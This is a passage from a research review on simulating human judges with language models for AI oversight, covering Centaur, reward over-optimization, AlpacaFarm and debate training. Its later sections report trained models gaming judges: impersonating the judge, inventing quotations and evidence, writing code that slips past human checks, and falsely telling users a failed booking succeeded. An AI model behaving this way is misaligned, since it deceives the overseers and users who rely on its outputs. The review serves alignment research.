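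Debaters in the COVID-19 study could cite web pages, so they could give judges new evidence. Debaters in the later study had only their own arguments, which mostly drew on facts the judge already knew and had been told to disbelieve. Debate may help a model that lacks information more than one that is playing a role.

These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in all these ways at once. A cleaner test would keep the debates and the model the same and change only the strength of the belief in the prompt.

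### Beliefs about the AI itself

Neither study gave its model judges a belief about how reliable the AI is, though people who supervise AI systems will usually have one. Recchia and colleagues studied how such a belief affects human judges in *Confirmation Bias*. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

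For each question, participants first said how likely each of two answers was. They then saw GPT-4's answer and an explanation, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After updating their estimates, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

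GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, so they did no better than if they had accepted GPT-4's answer every time. After the research, their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose even when those answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right.

Participants' comments help explain why. Several treated a failure to find anything against the AI's answer as evidence for it. That can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone whose search finds nothing should then raise their confidence to

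0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%

But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%, because 30% of the searches would expose the mistake. In the experiment it rose, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. However, only twelve of GPT-4's answers were wrong, so confusing or misleading online sources on some of those questions could partly explain the rise.

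The research questions also varied in quality. Experts thought only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

Adding a sentence about trusting AI to a model's prompt might reproduce the participants' deference, but reproducing how that belief affects their searches would be harder. The participants chose what to look up, misunderstood some of what they found, and stopped when time ran out. A model judge that only reads a finished transcript does none of these things.

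### Earlier attempts to simulate people by prompt

Social scientists were prompting language models to simulate people before AI safety researchers used the idea to simulate judges. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short life stories based on real respondents to American surveys. The model's answers to political questions often closely followed the patterns of answers in the matching groups. This helps in estimating how a group will vote, but it doesn't show that the model can predict which argument will mislead a particular person.

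In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) repeated four classic experiments with language models. They reproduced the main findings of three, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth asked for numerical estimates on general-knowledge questions. People's guesses vary widely, but some of the more advanced models repeatedly gave the exact answer, regardless of whom they were simulating. The researchers called this hyper-accuracy distortion. It may also explain GPT-4o's higher accuracy with COVID-19 personas.

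*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) reports a different fault. When a prompt named a demographic group, the models' answers varied less than those of real members. The answers could also be closer to what outsiders think the group believes than to what its members said. This fits the rigid way conditioned judges applied their assigned beliefs.

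"Digital twins" are meant to avoid such stereotypes by giving the model extensive information about one person, such as their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared twins with their human originals in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but personas built only from demographic details were just as accurate. The detailed information helped the twins capture differences between people, but the correlation with the real answers was still only about 0.2. For a simulated judge, that correlation matters more than the 75%, because a model can reach high accuracy by giving the most common answer for every person and still fail to identify the people whom a misleading argument would fool.

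## Language models trained on human behavioural data

Researchers can retrain a language model on records of what people did in experiments, which changes the model itself, whereas a prompt only tells it whom to imitate. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model retrained on data from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur is intended to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

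### A dataset of transcripts

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as plain text, including the instructions, everything the participant saw and every response. They marked where each response began and ended.

In one transcript, a participant chooses between two lotteries. Lottery N has an 80% chance of paying 4 points and otherwise pays nothing, while lottery U pays 3 points for certain. N is worth slightly more on average (3.2 points), but the participant presses U. In other experiments, people learn which of two slot machines pays better, predict the weather from tarot cards, or press a key when a letter matches the one they saw two letters earlier.

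An earlier version of the *Centaur* paper (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) lists some gaps in the data. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, most participants come from Western, educated populations, and the text format excludes experiments that can't be expressed in words.

### How Centaur is trained and scored

Centaur starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers left the original weights alone and added a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to each layer:

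Y = XW + s × X L₁ L₂

X is the layer's input, Y its output and W its original weights. L₁ and L₂ are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and s sets the size of the correction. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million numbers, but the two thin matrices together contain only 128,000. In total, the adapters added 0.15% to the model's parameters. Training took about five days on one processor. Training corrected the model only for mispredicting people's responses, so Centaur learned what participants do rather than how experimenters write instructions.

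The score for each response is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. A model that gave lottery U a 70% chance has a loss of 0.36, and one that gave it 20% has a loss of 1.61. Guessing between two options gives 0.69, as in the delivery-van experiment.

The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models from the research literature. A typical example is the Rescorla-Wagner model of how people learn what a slot machine is worth:

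V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the machine's value to the person, r is the latest reward and α is the speed of learning. If V is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the machine pays 1, V rises to 0.75. The model then applies the Boltzmann formula to the values of both machines. If the other machine's value is still 0.5 and β is 2.5, the person chooses this machine again 65% of the time.

### New people and new tasks

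Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on three experiments that differed from the training data. One changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task with two. The last used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, a type of task missing from the training data, Psych-101. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual responses, calculated from its average loss.

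| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. It also did well on six types of experiment outside its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

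The comparison somewhat disadvantages the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In the test with a third option, the cognitive model also used parameters from a two-option task, and it did little better than guessing (33%). This shows that its parameters transfer badly, but such a model might still describe the task if researchers fitted it to the new data.

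Centaur's predictions also contained information about how long people take to decide. People tend to answer more slowly when they are torn between options. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 38% for one based on the cognitive models' uncertainty.

### Predicting a choice versus making one

All these scores come from predicting one response at a time, with the person's real earlier responses in the prompt. This can make a poor model score well. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays out more often until round 50, when the odds reverse, and the player switches to the second after round 55. A model that always repeats the player's previous choice predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly. If the same model had to generate all the choices after the first,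 it would never switch machines.

Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. They used three tasks:

- **Reversing slot machines.** Centaur responded only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. An instruction-trained version of Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting individual choices.
- **The horizon task.** Players get either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People explore more when they have more choices left to benefit from what they learn. Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern, although the task was in its training data.
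- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.** Players have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. This task wasn't in the training data. Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do, and a model designed for the task beat it at both predicting and playing.

The first result has a weakness, because Namazova and colleagues generated the choices to be predicted with a Rescorla-Wagner model instead of collecting them from people. The second seems to contradict the *Nature* paper by Binz and colleagues, in which Centaur also played the horizon task by itself. It earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. But Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and overall exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players chose the better machine as the rounds went by. Centaur could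 match people on the first two measures even if its choices changed differently over the rounds.

This problem is less serious for a simulated judge that gives one verdict on a finished debate, because the judge has no earlier choices of its own to build on. It matters more when the judge questions the debaters over several rounds or updates its confidence after each speech. A simulated judge would also have no real person's earlier verdicts to work from, whereas Centaur was given a person's earlier choices in most of the tests it passed.

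### Regularities in the data

Some critics doubt that researchers can learn much about human thinking from Centaur's predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on behaviour that wasn't human. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. The human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern. This is evidence that Centaur had learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same training would have worked equally well on the artificial player. The reversal task gives the critics some support, since Centaur predicted choices generated by a formula better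 than Llama did.

Centaur may also pick up patterns in the answers without following the task. AInauten's short news item *This AI knew the answers but didn't understand the questions* cites new research as evidence that Centaur memorises patterns and doesn't think. Researchers could test this by changing only the instructions, for example by asking participants for the lottery they like least. If Centaur's predictions stayed the same, it would be ignoring the task. The same test could be used on a simulated judge, which should give different verdicts when told to assess accuracy than when told to assess style.

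### Limits that people have and Centaur lacks

Unlike people, Centaur has nothing in its design that makes it forget. It can use any part of a transcript, and transcripts run to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Psych-101 includes memory tests, so Centaur was trained on many examples of people forgetting letters and digits, but it has to learn forgetting as a pattern in their responses. It is unclear whether a pattern learned from lists of letters would carry over to a reader who has lost track of the second speech in a debate.

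Researchers can instead build human limits into the model. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* describes neural networks that did the same task as human participants, under different combinations of human constraints. Networks without constraints found the best strategy and behaved quite unlike people. The network with all the constraints that the researchers had inferred from people, including limits on working memory, matched human behaviour most closely.

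### Does the mechanism matter?

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to treating accurate predictions as evidence of human-like thought. They call this the ascription fallacy and compare it to explaining a bird's flight by studying an aeroplane. Centaur's training rewarded it for matching people's responses, so one would expect a good match whatever its internal processes.

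Da Pelo and colleagues support the argument with the two-step spaceship task. Other language models, which had no training on the task but were given retrieved information about its structure, fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had also reported that training made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans, but Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without such training could also reach high levels of agreement with the scans.

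If a simulated judge's verdicts match people's, researchers can reasonably ignore its mechanism for debates similar to those on which the match was tested. But debaters who are trying to win will produce arguments unlike any in the data, and the match is weak evidence of how people would judge those. A judge that makes mistakes for the same reasons as people would be a safer guide to their verdicts.

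Prediction can help to find those reasons, however. Binz and colleagues gave an example using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. Some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people count the approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5.
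2. They looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert approved of it.
3. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the better experts. The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

The result is a short formula that researchers can read and question. They could use the same procedure to find which predictable human errors a scripted judge leaves out. Even the comment *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

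### Training as an assistant makes models less like people

Developers first train a chatbot's base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects a model's ability to predict human behaviour.

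They used a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They compared base models from three open families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions, using the same loss as for Centaur. They report the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

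The post-trained version was worse in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. Among instruction-trained Qwen models, it also grew with each generation:

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-trained models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
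| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models themselves kept getting better at predicting people, so the growing gap doesn't mean that newer models know less about human behaviour.

Overconfidence may explain part of the post-trained models' worse results, but not all of it. If 70% of people pick the sure lottery, a model that gives that choice a probability of 99% has correctly identified the most common response but is penalised heavily for the other 30%. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often the response each model rated most likely was the one the person gave, which doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too.

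The gaps were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models absorb human rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits earlier research. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) raised the same concern in its title. A model that made this assumption would predict that the participant in the lottery experiment presses N because its average is higher. Binz and colleagues also cite studies in which early language models showed human-like biases, while newer ones with more post-training tended to answer more rationally.

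The researchers also put details about the person, such as age, education and questionnaire results, into the prompt as a short interview. This had almost no effect on the models' predictions (−0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments where age is known to affect behaviour.

Centaur shows that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. On tasks outside its training data, its average improvement was 0.28, twice the decline from training a model to reason. The effect seems to depend on whether the training rewards correct answers or human ones.

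### Judges built from chat models

Most of the model judges in debate experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are post-trained chat models. If post-training removes human errors, these judges will make too few of the mistakes that researchers want to study. This may help explain why, in the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was more accurate than the people it was meant to imitate. Newer and better chat models could make the problem worse.

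Post-trained models predicted people's behaviour less well in their normal chat format than when given a plain transcript, and the difference was largest for Qwen3. Researchers who question a model judge through a chat interface are therefore probably getting less human-like responses.

The effects are small, and the evidence for them comes from open models, because the comparison requires the base model, which most commercial developers don't release. The average gap is also small, but on the few questions where people are easy to mislead, the gap could be large or zero.

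Researchers could try a base model as the judge. They would write out the debate as the transcript of an experiment, stop just before the participant presses a key, and read off the probability the model assigns to each verdict. Instead of a single answer, this would give an estimate of how opinions might divide among many people. But the transcript would still have to make the imagined participant's ignorance plausible.

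Post-training changes how models write as well as how they choose. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training makes their output less like ordinary human text. This could affect experiments in which a simulated judge questions the debaters, because a debater may respond differently to a polished question than to a confused one.

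### From short choices to long arguments

Psych-101 contains about 24 tokens of text for each choice, and the average participant made 178 choices. In a slot-machine task, a handful of numbers can account for most of what a person does. A debate judge may read hundreds of words before giving a single verdict. Centaur can process a text of that length, but its training contains few examples of the errors such a judge can make, such as misreading a definition, overlooking a false step or trusting a quotation that doesn't support the claim.

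The logic questions are the closest of the *Nature* tests to this kind of reading, and they gave the weakest result. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 19% to people's responses, only 4 percentage points more than Llama did. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since people differ in how they answer hard questions. Psych-201 includes experiments somewhat closer to judging, on reading comprehension and spotting phishing emails. In the phishing task, as in a debate, people have to decide whether to trust a text whose author may want to deceive them. But deciding whether an email is genuine takes less sustained reasoning than following an argument through several speeches.

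Reward models are in one sense closer than Centaur to a simulated human judge, because they are trained on human judgements of AI outputs. But their training data usually don't record what the annotator knew or which answer was correct, whereas psychology experiments often have a known payoff or a right answer. A version of Centaur for oversight would need transcripts of many people judging AI arguments on questions where researchers know the correct answer.

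Such data are scarce, and the human debate studies described above each collected hundreds of verdicts rather than millions. When Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on human judges' reasoning, it became less accurate, but a less accurate judge may still simulate people better.

A forum proposal from 2025 would use Psych-101 in debates more directly. One debater, Eve, would be a model trained on Psych-101 and free to use persuasive tricks such as framing. Another model trained on the same data, Bob, would give each claim a risk score:

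risk = Σ w × f

Here f measures how strongly the claim uses a particular bias, w is a weight taken from psychological research, and the sum covers all the biases. If the score passed a threshold, such as 0.7, the system would either withhold the claim from the human judge or show it with a warning. The study would also measure the judges' sensitivity and confidence for each claim.

Nobody has tested the proposal, and its author says it is an open question whether such a model could detect manipulation in long arguments. Psych-101 trains a model to respond as participants do, which doesn't necessarily teach it to persuade them or recognise when someone else is trying to. A use closer to this training would be to have the model predict the verdict with and without the suspect claim in the debate. Researchers could then show the two versions to separate groups of people and see whether the claim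 shifts their verdicts as much as the model predicts.

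## Training an AI against a simulated judge

Researchers usually compare a simulated judge with people on ordinary outputs, but training changes which outputs an AI produces. Suppose a simulated judge agrees with people on 99% of a model's answers, but the other 1% are wrong answers that the judge scores above all the rest. If the model writes one answer to each question, it submits one of these wrong answers 1% of the time. If it writes 100 answers and submits the one the judge scores highest, that rises to 63%. With 500 answers, it rises to 99%, even though the judge still agrees with people on 99% of ordinary answers.

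Reinforcement learning does a similar search by repeatedly sampling answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The AI doesn't have to plan any deception, unlike the dishonest debaters in proofs about oversight. Researchers call it over-optimization when further training raises the judge's score but lowers true quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

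### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
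2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict these choices.
3. They optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked what happened to the gold score.

They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used

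d = √KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is zero when n is 1 and grows slowly with n. Two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how strongly the harm builds up. This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter. The researchers estimated both from the data, separately for each method.

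With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β = 2. The gold score there is α²/4β = 1. Since d = 2 means a KL of 4, the peak comes at about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The two methods' distances aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement.

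One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a passage about tornadoes. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The gold score recovered with 30,000 answers, because results for single questions are erratic and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

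Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding the usual RLHF penalty for departing from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

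"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Under the paper's assumptions, random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's.

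*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It is less clear how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number but found no explicit law for it.

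In this set-up the simulated human is right by definition, so the experiment measures how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates and leaves out how far the judge departs from the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also expect that their formulas may not hold for AI systems that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### Adding human inconsistency

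A simulated judge can also hide over-optimization, as Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted a cheap simulator for developing training methods before using them with real annotators. Their first simulated annotator, GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with the majority of three human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%).

In one study, people's approval of models trained on human preferences rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. When models were trained on GPT-4's preferences and evaluated by GPT-4, their ratings did not fall. A researcher with only the GPT-4 results would have concluded that developers can safely optimize for much longer than they can. The simulation also ranked best-of-1,024 sampling well above reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results.

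GPT-4 was too consistent to simulate human judges well. A single verdict differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, but only 10% of the time for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. This raised the rate of disagreement to 43%, and over-optimization appeared. Random reversals alone seemed to be enough to produce it, but the effect was strongest when they were combined with a variety of annotators. The researchers suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, which leaves more errors for the AI to exploit during training.

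AlpacaFarm validated its simulator by comparing how eleven systems ranked in simulation and in a pipeline that used human feedback. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.94 without finished models such as ChatGPT, for which only the evaluation differed between the two pipelines. The simulator was therefore a good guide to which method works best, at least for simple one-turn instructions and models built on one small Llama model.

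Adding noise to a simulated judge doesn't reproduce people's systematic errors. GPT-4 also graded models trained on its own preferences, so its consistent mistakes would have counted as successes. Researchers need a standard independent of the judge to detect those mistakes.

### When the judge is a language model

Mathematics provides such a standard, because software can check the final answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics to study reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's verdicts are the training reward. The study trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the trained model could at the start.

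In the direct version, a debater called Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, a second debater, Bob, criticised the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained on them.

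| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With direct training, accuracy peaked and then declined while the judge's score kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

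The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily under direct training but held up much longer under debate.

In the transcripts from direct training, Alice won votes by writing in an authoritative tone, declaring problems flawed, and inserting commentary as if she were the judge or Bob. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

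Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, performance on new problems fell more for the model trained on correct answers than for the one trained on the judge's votes. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas solving each problem takes specific skills. If so, an AI could learn a trick from a few questions where it works and then use it everywhere.

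Debate had its own form of judge hacking. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The main runs limited him to between 50 and 150 words. He still often quibbled about a problem's wording, and late in training he rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. He invented quotations when the judge couldn't reason step by step and had to answer in under 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob made that judge more reliable.

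In a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they mostly don't care what Bob does, because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. But they concede that the word limit might also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues found that debate training raised accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

The comparison between debate and direct training isn't perfectly even, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, for stability, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Some of the delay in judge hacking could come from this gentler training. But accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed there, which is evidence against that explanation. The study pooled three direct runs and four debate runs, with only one run for the correct-answer condition,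 so the 45% figure is a rough estimate.

### Wrong answers that fool several models

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a larger gap between judged and actual accuracy in a simpler set-up. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics questions and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Training taught it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers to new questions, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before.

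When Zhou used the original version of the model as a fixed judge, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%, so the model had not simply become a more lenient judge. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's acceptance rate stayed in line with accuracy.

The possible damage depends on how often the AI is wrong:

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

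At 20% accuracy, the gap can't exceed 80 points, and in this experiment it reached about 74. Zhou had deliberately lowered accuracy by preventing the model from reasoning at length before answering. In a run that allowed reasoning, accuracy started at 84%, so the gap couldn't exceed 16 points, and it was 9. An AI that already answers most questions correctly has few errors to disguise, so the danger is greatest on tasks near the limit of its ability.

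The wrong answers also fooled models that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after one round of training.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

Training the AI against the panel of three raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The three models all tend to accept whatever looks plausible, so training the AI to satisfy all of them at once pushes it further toward plausible-looking answers.

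Zhou found that telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if in doubt still left it accepting 72% of wrong answers to these questions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. When the smallest model used the same method to judge code it mostly couldn't write, the gap between its verdicts and the truth grew. The method therefore helps least when the judge can't solve the problem itself, which is when scalable oversight is most needed. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a reply whose author is founding a company that assesses automated judges, makes a similar point in its title.

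Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, the effect appeared in three of five runs.

### Do the same weaknesses appear in people?

A trick that an AI learns by training against a simulated judge may or may not work on people. People may also fall for tricks that the simulated judge would reject. The table shows the consequences of each case.

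| Who falls for the trick | Effect of training on the simulated judge | What an experiment on the simulated judge suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The AI learns to mislead people | The danger is real |
| Only the simulated judge | The AI learns a trick that people reject | The danger is greater than it is |
| Only people | Training gives the AI no reason to learn the trick | The AI is safer than it is |

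In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether training on a stand-in for human judges can produce an AI that misleads real people. They trained small language models against three automatic stand-ins. Two were reward models for questions about long stories, one based on the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The third, for programming, approved any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

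The researchers then asked real people to judge 250 answers from each model before and after training. For the story questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Stand-in used in training | Answers people approved | Verdicts people got wrong | Wrong answers people approved |
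|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human verdicts on stories | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Two simple tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. With the first stand-in, people's error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but avoided the mistakes people usually look for.

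Training an AI against the simulated programming judge produced programs that misled people, even though the judge's verdicts correlated with a person's almost as strongly as two people's did with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). The resemblance probably made this more likely, because a simulated judge that copies people's shortcuts rewards an AI for exploiting them.

Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, and people might have caught more errors with more time. Their results also show only the overall effect on people, so an AI may have learned some tricks that fooled the simulated judge but not people.

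In AlpacaFarm, a model's gains with simulated judges didn't carry over to human judges. Reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated annotators raised the model's simulated win rate against a reference model from 37% to 47%, but its win rate with human judges went from 44% to 43%. A model trained on GPT-4's more consistent preferences reached 50% with human judges, and one trained on human preferences reached 55%. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the simulator that best reproduces the problems of human feedback isn't the best for training a model to deploy.

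In that study, people and simulated annotators shared one weakness, a preference for longer answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. The rhetorical tricks in the detective study by Liu and colleagues also worked on language models and people, though no AI had learned them in training.

Neither Zhou nor Kenton and colleagues showed their trained models' answers to people. Zhou's results make it likely that wrong answers that fool one language model will fool others, but language models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people lack. A person would probably notice Alice pretending to be the judge, but might be more easily persuaded by her confident tone or skipped steps. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters were closely related models, and that people supervising a far more capable AI might fail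 in quite different ways.

### Users who are easier to influence

Chatbot users also have needs and hopes that a judge of mathematics doesn't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues built some of these into simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics.

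The chatbot started with ordinary safety training but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

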